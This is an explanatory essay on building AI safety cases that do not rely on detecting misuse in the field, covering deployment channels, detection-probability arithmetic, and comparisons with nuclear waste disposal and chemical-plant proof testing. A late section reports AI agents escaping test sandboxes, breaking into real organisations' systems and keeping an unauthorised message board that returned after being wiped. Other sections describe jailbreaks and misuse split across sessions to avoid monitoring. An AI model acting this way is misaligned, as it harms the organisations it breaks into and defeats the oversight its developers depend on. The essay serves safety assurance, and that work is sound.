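# Building AI safety arguments that do not rely on detecting field incidents

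## What a safety argument is and where it uses field reports

A safety argument, which engineers usually call a safety case, is a structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. It later spread to fields such as car-making, healthcare and high-rise building. AI developers adopted it recently, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in the frameworks that govern their most capable models.

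Developers often argue that a model is safe to release partly because they will notice misuse or failures in the field and respond. This argument is reasonable for a service that keeps records of its use, but much less so for a model that people download and run on their own machines, because the developer has no such records.

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for instance that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results. The reasoning explains why the evidence, if correct, makes the claim true.

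### A worked example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete safety argument for a hypothetical developer. Without protection, the developer's AI assistant would give real help to a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend) attempting large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to base its argument on its safeguards, the measures that stop or limit harmful use, rather than on the model being too weak to be dangerous. It has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it filters requests and answers, checks identities and bans accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and retrains the model and filters on newly found ones every 24 hours.

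The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a given class of harm above a threshold, which the developer might express in expected deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can push risk past the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm. The evidence is expert assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities.
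- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, risk along that pathway stays below the threshold. The evidence is a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, together with a written policy of correcting the deployment within one month of identifying excessive risk.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the deployment lasts. The evidence is the developer's own commitments, plus a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them.

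Most of the work goes into estimating the risk. The developer pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and measures how long they need to get harmful requests answered. A novice would have to spend that time too, so the developer adds it to the effort an attempt requires. It then multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a success would do. From this it subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist.

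One month is a placeholder, but Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could defend such a figure. They simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards, caused by a jailbreak that works on every request. With their example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would act in time. They describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the three-month figure should not be relied on outside the example. They say one month is too slow if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

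### Field incidents, and who hears of them

A field incident is a harmful use or failure of a model after its release, whether or not anyone notices it. People often use "incident" to mean a reported one, but a safety argument that does this is flawed. It needs to distinguish between an incident happening, someone noticing it, and the developer learning of it.

Suppose a thief steals a bank's credentials for an AI service and uses the model to prepare a break-in at another company. The target may discover the break-in weeks later and never learn that a model was used. The bank may notice the stolen credentials, close the account and tell nobody. The developer will learn of the misuse only if its own monitoring detects it or if the bank or the target reports it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen customer credentials among recent attempts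 at misuse and describes them as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

The detection probability is the chance that a field incident comes to the knowledge of those responsible for the safety argument. It can be low even when every link in the chain looks tolerable. If people notice four in ten incidents and recognise the model's part in them, and one in four of those cases reaches the developer, the detection probability is 10 per cent. (These numbers are invented. Nobody should expect to know the real ones with much precision.)

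People also have to know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems. Some misuse is also invisible in any single exchange. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from an honest security engineer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. A developer can therefore miss an incident even when it handles every request itself.

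### What the developer can see, stop and withdraw

A deployment channel is a route by which a model reaches users. Many business customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. By default, OpenAI keeps records of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction individually.

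Both companies have since worked on an intermediate arrangement in which the customer holds the records and software searches them automatically. In Anthropic's version, the customer also holds the encryption keys. According to Metz's report on its early rollout in November 2026, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, when the software finds a possible problem, the customer gets the details and decides how to respond, while Anthropic gets an alert but cannot open the data.

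| Deployment channel | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged API | Prompts, answers and filter results, for as long as it keeps the logs | Single requests, and accounts with a suspicious history | The model, for one customer or for everyone |
| ZDR service | Each request during processing, through automated checks; afterwards only limited safety signals | Requests that look harmful on their own, and a customer's access | The model, or the ZDR arrangement itself |
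| Customer-held logs | Alerts without the conversations behind them; at OpenAI, their category and severity | Requests as they arrive, and access after an alert | The model, for one customer or for everyone |
| Third-party cloud | Depends on the arrangement: on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic says, retained data stays with the cloud provider | Requests that filters in the service catch; action on accounts may need the provider | The model, with the provider's cooperation |
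| Customer-run copy | Only what the customer chooses or has agreed to report | Nothing directly; refusals trained into the model may still work | Updates and permission to use the model; the copy itself only if the customer deletes it |
| Open weights | Only public reports and whatever users volunteer | Nothing; users can modify the model and train its refusals away | The official download; existing copies stay in use |

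An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run and modify. Once someone else has the parameters, the developer can no longer monitor how that copy is used or intervene. With a ZDR service, the developer gives up most of its view of how the model is used but keeps nearly all of its control over it. For example, OpenAI reserves the right to end ZDR for a particular customer on particular models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, but must first notify the customer in writing. Ending ZDR helps with later conversations but cannot recover those OpenAI never kept.

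Channel names can mislead, since "third-party cloud" covers very different arrangements. On Claude Platform on AWS, which is also an Amazon service, Anthropic itself handles the retained data. Hosted services may also become more opaque. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing.

An unobserved channel is one in which the developer cannot see what users do with the model, or sees too little to recognise an incident. Customer-run copies and open weights normally qualify whatever the harm. A ZDR service may qualify for some harms and not others. A filter can catch a blunt request for help with a weapon as it comes in, but may miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking sessions. Because monitoring varies by harm and developers often sell one model through several channels at once, a safety argument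 has to specify both the channel and the harm.

### The three jobs of detection

Detection can serve as evidence when a developer points to months of use without a known serious incident and infers that the model, or a successor much like it, is safe. Lee and colleagues include operational and field data among their seven families of evidence, which is reasonable in principle. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the literature on AI safety cases presents a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at deployment, which they say no other safety-critical industry would accept. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes stay in the air. Their complaint is about relying on testing at release, but it applies more strongly to a field record with no known incidents, because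 testers are at least looking for problems.

Detection can also protect by stopping misuse before the harm is complete. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them, and in the worst cases reports them to the authorities. The developer includes bans directly in the risk estimate by measuring how much time an attacker would lose to a ban and adding it to the red team's results. Retraining on new jailbreaks protects in the same way, because some of the jailbreaks come from what the filters catch in live use.

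The last use of field reports is to trigger revisions to the argument. New jailbreaks appear and users find new purposes, so an argument that was sound at release can later fail to hold. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a document for the whole life of a system, up to its decommissioning. The Clymer example is better designed for this than it might look, because most of its warnings come from the developer's own red team, which continues after release and searches social media and black markets for new methods. The developer therefore doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain, but it must be able to change the deployment once a warning comes.

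### How the argument fails without showing it

Each of these uses fails in a channel that nobody observes. A record without incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody could have recorded one. Protection stops working when the developer cannot link one suspicious request to the next or cannot cut off access. A trigger that depends on field reports never fires because no reports arrive.

Take the worked example and move it from a logged API to a ZDR service. The filters still run and the developer can still ban a customer. But it no longer keeps the conversations in which a new jailbreak appeared, so it has less to retrain on, and an attacker who spreads requests over many sessions will look suspicious less often. The estimated time-cost of bans is now too high. With open weights the damage is far worse. The argument relied on a judgement that no outsider would be motivated and able to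 remove the safeguards, and now every user is able to. Correcting the deployment within one month is impossible, because existing copies are out of reach. (Clymer and colleagues confine their example to safeguards on an API and leave arguments for open-weight release out of its scope. The mistake would lie with a developer who borrowed it for another channel.)

This is dangerous because the wording of the argument need not change. The promise to correct a deployment takes effect only when the developer identifies excessive risk, so a developer that never identifies any never breaks it. "The safeguards will stay in place" can be written about a hosted service or about a file on a stranger's laptop, and a red-team result obtained with bans and filters switched on can be reused in an argument about copies that have neither. The example does contain a claim that would expose the problem, which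 is that the safeguards in the tests are a cautious stand-in for those in deployment. A reviewer should check that claim separately for every channel, and should ask what information each protective measure needs and who would supply it.

The developer has four possible remedies. It can make stronger pre-release claims, whose evidence is complete before deployment. The most direct of these is an inability claim, meaning a claim that the model lacks the capability a given harm requires. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates inability claims from arguments that rest on mitigations. The developer can also make conservative assumptions about whatever it cannot observe, so that any error would overstate the risk. It can restrict deployment, and withhold a model from unobserved channels once its capabilities reach a level at which unseen misuse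 would be too harmful. Or it can continue monitoring but give detection no credit in the safety argument, so that the claim of safety has to hold without it.

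## What a quiet field record can prove

Suppose people have used a model 100 million times since its release and the developer has heard of no serious incidents. That record puts an upper limit on how often such incidents happen, but the limit depends as much on the probability that the developer would hear of an incident as on the number of uses.

### The limit that a clean record supports

Let n be the number of uses, p the chance that any one use leads to an incident, and d the chance that the developer detects an incident when one occurs. Each use then has a chance of p × d of producing a detected incident. Assuming for now that the uses are independent, the chance that all n look clean is (1 − pd)^n, which is close to e^(−npd) when pd is small.

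The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−npd) to 0.05 gives npd ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/(nd). If p were higher, the developer would have had a more than 95% chance of hearing about at least one incident.

| Detection probability | 95% upper limit on p after 100 million clean uses | Expected incidents at that limit |
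|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 100 million | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

The last column is 3/d, which does not depend on n. Ten times as much use with no known incident makes the limit per use ten times tighter, but the number of incidents that may have gone unseen stays the same. This matters for a developer whose risk threshold is a yearly total, because the total does not shrink as a product becomes more popular.

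It's also easy to use the wrong n by counting all uses instead of only attempts to cause the harm in question. Requests to tidy spreadsheets provide no evidence about what happens when someone tries to make a weapon with the model. If one use in 100,000 is a serious attempt (an invented figure), 100 million uses contain only 1,000 attempts. The upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.3% with perfect detection and 30% with a detection probability of 0.01. The developer also doesn't know how many attempts were made in a channel it can't observe.

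### When the detection probability is itself in doubt

The formula treats d as known, but it rarely is. A Bayesian calculation, which starts from prior odds and updates them on the evidence, shows the effect of not knowing d.

Suppose a developer gives even odds to two hypotheses about a deployment, that the expected number of incidents over the period is ten or that there are none. The developer then hears of no incidents. The probability of this is e^(−10d) under the first hypothesis, where d is the chance that the developer hears about any given incident, and 1 under the second.

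If d = 0.5, the chance of silence under the ten-incident hypothesis is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Silence then lowers the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 0.007/(1 + 0.007), also about 0.7%, which nearly rules it out. If d = 0.05, the chance of silence is 61%, and the probability of the hypothesis only falls to 0.61/1.61, or 38%, so the developer learns very little.

Now suppose that the developer can't tell whether its monitoring works, and thinks d equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. The chance of silence under the ten-incident hypothesis is the average of 0.7% and 100%, about 50%, and the hypothesis still has a probability of about 33.5%. If use grows a hundredfold, so that the hypothesis predicts a thousand incidents, continued silence lowers that probability only to 33.3%. All the remaining probability comes from the case in which d is 0, where silence is certain however many incidents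 occur.

If q is the prior probability that the channel is completely blind, the floor (starting from even odds) is q/(1 + q). A 10% chance of blindness leaves a floor of about 9%. To get below 1%, the developer has to be about 99% sure that its monitoring works at all. Silence also makes blindness more likely. In the example, it raises the probability that d = 0 from 50% to 67%. The developer would learn more from running planted misuse through the channel to see whether anyone notices than from another quiet year, but it can only do this on a hosted service, not for copies on strangers' machines.

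### The conditions behind the numbers

Engineers have used this kind of arithmetic for decades, and the people who know it best are strict about when it applies. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, were responding to developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from a product's operating history and conclude that it met a given safety level. They give the length of failure-free record that different reliability targets require. (A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.)

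| Acceptable chance of failure | Clean record needed for 95% confidence | Clean record needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |

The 3 in the middle column is the 3 in 3/(nd), with d set to 1. Ladkin and Littlewood explicitly require perfect detection, meaning that someone observed and recorded every failure, including failures that other faults masked. They also require no false alarms.

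They also require the inputs in future use to have a distribution identical to that of the inputs in the record. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating history doesn't include that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant. The software will fail for a new customer whose data occasionally includes it, even though the customer's use otherwise matches the history. A jailbreak is a close parallel, since it is also an unusual input that makes a system behave in a way its ordinary record gives no hint of.

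The probability of failure must also stay constant, and one run must not affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that a client could use its detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, even though that looks like far more than enough. Their reason is that each run from start-up to shut-down is a long sequence of inputs that will probably never recur.

An AI model in general use meets none of these conditions. People find new uses for it, and one published jailbreak can raise p for all users overnight, so incidents are not independent either. Dividing by d corrects for imperfect detection but not for changes in use. For a model released to the public, 3/(nd) is therefore best read as the lowest upper bound on p that a quiet record could support if the other conditions held.

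*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that even if every failure is detected, operating experience cannot practically show that a system meets some reliability targets. Some flight-critical aircraft systems, for example, are required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing that from operation alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no firm view of the failure rate. After seeing a system run for some period without failing, such as a year, that person should give only even odds that it will get through another period of the same length.

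### Combining a clean record with prior judgement

Experts judge a system by how its makers built and tested it as well as by its field record, and a clean record can add to the other evidence. But combining the two in a Bayesian calculation normally requires a full prior distribution, meaning how likely the expert thinks each possible failure rate is, and few experts can honestly supply one.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, need only a single statement from the expert, such as "I am 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005". They then search all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the worst answer, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*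 (2022) explains that a prior more pessimistic than this "worst-case" one would contradict something the expert has said.

In the example, before any operating evidence, the worst case places the 99% exactly at 0.0005 and the other 1% at certain failure. The expert's probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. That is 21 times the figure the expert was nearly sure of. Clean demands improve it quickly, because a system that fails often would soon have given itself away:

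| Clean demands observed | Failure probability the expert can safely claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

The number never drops below 0.0005, however long the record, because the expert has not said how the probability is spread below that point. It can go lower if the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. If that prior probability is 50%, 1,000 clean demands bring the number down to about 0.00019. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be that it lacks the capability the harm requires. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, for some required reliability levels, no amount of clean operation is enough after a single observed failure, because a cautious assessor can no longer suppose that the software is free of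 faults.

Bishop and colleagues also assume a perfect oracle, meaning that whoever judges each demand reports every failure and no false ones. A channel that nobody observes has no oracle, so the expert stays on the first row of the table however many times the system is used. On that row, nearly all of the 0.0105 comes from the 1% doubt. Replacing the claim of 0.0005 with one ten times better would only lower the total to about 0.01005. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with no operating evidence, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000. So a developer that can't observe use should focus on reducing doubt about its existing claims, and it has to do that before release.

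### How much goes unreported

Nobody has measured d for AI misuse, but researchers have measured something similar for medicines. Most countries rely on doctors, and sometimes patients, to report suspected side effects to a regulator. To find out how many cases go unreported, researchers closely monitor a group of patients, count their side effects, and check how many of them reached the regulator.

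Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If AI incidents were detected at the same 6% rate, the upper limit on p would be about 17 times higher than with perfect detection, and a record with no reported incidents would be compatible with 50 expected incidents.

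Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often in some places, but many still go unreported. Among the 19 studies in the review that looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction that is hard to overlook because the skin detaches. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. An Australian hospital in the same review reported far more, covering 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Swiss law obliges health professionals to report serious reactions, but according to *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studies there found reports for only 3% to 12% of the hospital admissions and readmissions that such reactions caused.

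The rate also varies widely between products. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of side effects reported to the US Food and Drug Administration with the number expected from how widely doctors prescribed each drug. For statins, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the drug and the side effect. For biological drugs and drugs with a narrow margin between a safe and a harmful dose, regulators received reports of roughly 20% to 33% of the minimum number of serious events expected. In the Valencia region of Spain, *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* found reports for 19 of 69 cases of this nerve disorder after vaccination. The share was 61% for one type of vaccine and 16% for another, although the illness and the reporting office were the same. Regulators had publicly linked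 the syndrome to the first type, which may be part of the reason. A developer therefore can't assume that a detection probability for one harm or product applies to another.

An AI developer with a logged API can search its own records instead of waiting for volunteers to report incidents, so it may well detect more of them than a drug regulator would. For downloaded weights, volunteer reports are the only source, and they are less reliable than doctors' reports because a doctor knows which drugs the patient took, while the victim of a break-in may never learn that a model was involved. For deliberate misuse in unobserved channels, even a detection probability of 0.06 is probably optimistic.

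### What OpenAI and Anthropic found out late

Detection can also be slow where the records are good, as two cases from July 2026 show. Both involved the developers' own tests, not use by customers, so they aren't strictly field incidents. That should, if anything, have made detection easier, because the companies had full access to what their models had done.

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a warning sign from before the break-in, an unauthorised message board among the agents that came back after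 being wiped.

Anthropic took longer to find its incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own test transcripts, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three by 24 July. Anthropic had held the evidence for roughly three months before anyone looked for it.

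In this case, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet. Before the review, someone who saw no incidents in those runs and assumed perfect detection would have used 3/n to calculate an upper limit of about 1 in 47,000 per run. The review found a rate of about 1 in 23,500, twice that limit. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, but the error came from assuming a detection probability of 1 when it had been close to zero, not from the formula.

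Delay also makes d depend on the incident's age. If incidents of some kind typically take three months to surface, a quiet record provides almost no evidence about whether any occurred in the last three months. Those months matter most after a new release. With zero data retention or downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no data to search in its one-day search.

### Would large harms be noticed anyway?

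A developer might accept all this but reply that it is worried about large harms, which get noticed whether or not anyone is monitoring the model. This is partly right, and the argument is strongest for accidents. If a coding assistant deletes a company's files, the company knows what happened and which product did it, and has good reason to complain, even if it runs the model on its own machines. If many such customers report nothing, that is real evidence that the model does not do this often.

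Misuse is different because the person who knows that a model was involved has the most reason to hide it. Many serious harms are also designed to go unnoticed. Espionage works best when the target never finds out, and a large fraud can consist of thousands of losses too small for anyone to investigate. Preparations for an attack may leave no trace outside the attacker's own computer. Organisations also don't reliably notice intrusions. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three organisations Claude broke into had not noticed.

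Attribution can fail even when everybody notices the harm. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could work that out because the agents had been running on its own systems. If an attacker had used an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have had logs to compare with the victim's. Investigators might suspect a model had helped, but several models could have produced the same code, and the attacker might have modified the one they used. The harm would appear in the news but be missing from every developer's field record, so d would be zero in the safety argument.

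The remaining harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are so large that nobody could miss them and investigators would keep working until they found the cause. Even if we assume d = 1 for these harms, the length of the record limits what it can prove. By the same reasoning, one year without such an event gives a 95% upper limit of three events per year. To show from the absence of catastrophe alone that its model causes fewer than one such event per thousand years, a developer would need 3,000 quiet years.

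## How other industries assure what they cannot watch

Radioactive waste stays dangerous for longer than any company or government has lasted, so the people who bury it need a safety argument that still holds when nobody is left to check. Deep disposal is therefore the closest parallel to releasing a model into channels the developer can't see. Chemical plants, reactors and aircraft have staff present, but they face a related problem because a protective device can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed.

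### Waste that nobody will guard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many countries adopt in their own regulations. Its *Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (SSR-5, 2011) requires the operator of a disposal site to ensure safety "by passive means to the fullest extent possible" and to minimise the need for action after closure. Passive safety comes from the properties of the site and the materials, such as rock that lets little water through or containers that corrode slowly, and works without anyone having to act. The IAEA requires this because later generations may never start, or may abandon, the maintenance or surveillance that a plan expects of them, and the chance that this has happened grows with time.

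This applies more strictly to more dangerous waste. A geological repository, which lies at least a few hundred metres down and can take the most dangerous waste, must not depend on long-term human control. A site near the surface may rely on human control for some decades or centuries, but its operator must restrict what it accepts so that someone who digs into the site after control has lapsed would still receive a radiation dose within set limits.

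To meet the design limits, the operator has to show that natural processes at the site would give the person most likely to be exposed either no more than 0.3 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year or a risk of fatal cancer or serious hereditary effects of the order of 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit for a member of the public from all planned sources combined is 1 mSv a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends the same dose and risk figures for geological disposal as the design limits, and Britain's Health Protection Agency (HPA) recommended the same risk limit.

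The IAEA has separate criteria for cases where people break into the waste by accident, for instance while drilling or mining. If the intrusion would give people living nearby a dose of less than 1 mSv a year, the operator does not need to do more about it. Between 1 and 20 mSv, the operator should make reasonable efforts to reduce the likelihood or the consequences. Above 20 mSv, it has to consider another way of disposing of the waste.

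No operator could use a clean record to demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, because that would take about 300,000 years without an incident, even with perfect detection. The operator has to calculate the risk from what is known about rock, water, metal and radioactive decay. The IAEA warns that the uncertainties become so large in the very distant future that the criteria may no longer be a reasonable basis for decisions. It also says that a calculated dose below the 0.3 mSv limit isn't enough for a regulator to accept the safety case, because the operator must show that it has made protection as good as it reasonably can.

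The rules on retrieving radioactive waste also bear directly on AI. Some countries require that future generations be able to retrieve the waste, and the IAEA allows designs that make this easier. But it doesn't allow safety standards to be relaxed because retrieval may be possible. The operator has to make the same safety case as if the waste were staying there permanently.

The second rule is about monitoring. The IAEA requires it before and during operation, and after closure only if it is part of the safety case. Monitoring is meant to confirm that conditions are as the safety case assumed. It may also give early warning and reassure the public, but a geological repository has to be safe without it. The monitoring programme must not make the closed site less safe. For example, operators cannot leave open a shaft that lets instruments reach the waste but also lets water out.

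### A repository that has to last 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a practical example of such an argument. Since 1999 the US Department of Energy has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production there, in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether the site complies with the rules. The Department must show that, over 10,000 years, total releases have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set amount and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that amount.

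The argument starts from the salt, which has lain there for about 250 million years. It would have dissolved if fresh water had been flowing through it. Salt also creeps under pressure, so it slowly closes around the waste. The Department calculates that there will be practically no release if nobody disturbs the site.

People are harder to account for, because the site is in an oil and gas region. The EPA lets the Department count on active controls, such as guards and fences, to keep drillers away for no more than 100 years after disposal. For the other 99% of the period, the Department has to assume that people who don't know about the waste will drill for resources at a rate based on the previous century of drilling in the region. Nearly all the calculated releases come from these imagined boreholes. The Department then runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain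 quantities and compares the spread of releases with the two limits.

The Department has to reapply for certification every five years, and it has had to raise the assumed drilling rate as the region's oil industry has grown. Observation therefore still matters, but the Department observes the drilling around the site, which anyone can count. An AI developer could also use public information to make its assumptions more severe. For example, it could look at how easily people strip the safeguards from other companies' downloadable models.

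Waste disposal offers a useful rule: a safety claim should hold even if nobody is watching and nobody comes back. The rule works there because the physics is well understood and the waste doesn't change its behaviour (it even becomes less dangerous as it decays). A regulator also examines the case before the operator may go ahead. Regulators and specialists approve of the method, and its logic is good, but nobody has yet observed a repository for 10,000 years, so it has no record of success comparable to aviation's.

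### Protective devices that fail silently

A chemical plant may have a valve that shuts off a reactor vessel if the pressure rises too high. In most years the valve isn't needed. If it seizes up in March and the pressure rises in October, the plant has been unprotected for seven months without anyone knowing. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for calculating how much it matters. Staff find such failures by proof testing, which means operating the device at regular intervals to check that it still works.

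The measure is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device doesn't work when the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. The chance that the device has failed by time t after a good test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This approximation rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives this simplified formula in *Partial Proof Testing Example*. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it can also be read as the share of the test interval that the device spends out of action.

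Suppose the valve has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The average probability of failure on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which means an average of about 38 hours a year without protection. Halving the test interval halves both numbers.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Average hours unprotected per year |
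|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.00037 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.0022 | 19 |
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 38 |
| Never, over a 20-year life | 0.083 | 725 |

(The last row uses the exact exponential because λt is no longer small.) The valve is equally well made in every row, but without tests it is about 19 times less dependable, only because a failure can stay hidden for so long.

Companies also use the formula in reverse. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, under which this calculation determines how often staff test. If the plant needs an average of 0.001, T has to be 2,000 hours, so staff must test the valve about every 12 weeks or use one that fails less often.

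All this assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call that assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", because a realistic test could mean deliberately disrupting a running process, which may be impractical or dangerous. A more careful calculation separates failures the test can reveal, which last until the next test, from those it can't, which last for the rest of the device's life.

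If the yearly test catches 90% of the valve's failures and the valve stays in place for 20 years, the two parts are 0.9 × 0.0044 and 0.1 × 0.0876, which add up to about 0.0127, nearly three times the original figure. Testing every six months reduces this only to 0.0107, a drop of about 16% instead of the 50% expected from the simple formula. An article for automation engineers, *Safety*, makes the same point, that the interval matters little if the test misses the important failures.

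An engineer may therefore rely on a device only while someone keeps testing it, and only against failures that the test would reveal. This works in a chemical plant because companies buy many near-identical valves and can count how often they fail, and because inspectors can shut down a plant that skips its tests. It also depends on the pressure rising for reasons unrelated to whether the valve is broken. HSE limits the formula to devices that have to act at most once a year and no more than twice as often as staff test them.

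### Help that a reactor must survive without

Engineers who analyse nuclear accidents go further and leave some real protection out of their calculations. They check whether the plant would stay within safe limits in a defined set of accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. According to the summary of the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the aim is to confirm that the plant's equipment and its operators' actions together keep releases of radioactive material below acceptable limits. The result depends on which equipment and operator actions the engineers may count.

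Analysts of reactor accidents, by long-standing convention, rely only on equipment that the plant has classified and qualified for safety duties. Many of a reactor's ordinary pumps and power supplies would probably keep running in a real accident, but analysts assume that they help only if the rules specifically allow it. Otherwise, analysts include them only where their running would make the accident worse.

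*Reactor Safety Reference Levels* (2007), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), requires the analyst to assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment on top of the accident itself. If the plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one, the analyst must assume that one doesn't start. WENRA makes an exception for a passive component, such as a pipe or a tank, if there is good reason to think it is very unlikely to fail.

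Nuclear safety analyses can count on operators to respond to a fault, but only after a delay. The delay is commonly 30 minutes, though details vary by country. Until then, automatic or passive systems must control the fault without operator help, unless the designers can justify relying on faster action. Operators need this time to work out what is happening, and their first guess may be wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling within minutes, which helped turn a manageable fault into a partial meltdown.

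Operators can still act sooner or use whatever equipment still works, and plants train them to do so. Engineers also run separate probabilistic studies that count ordinary equipment. The no-credit rule applies only to whether the plant would be safe enough without that help. It works because engineers can calculate how fast a core heats up without cooling, reactor designs change slowly and under control, and the regulator can refuse a licence.

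### Hidden failures in aircraft

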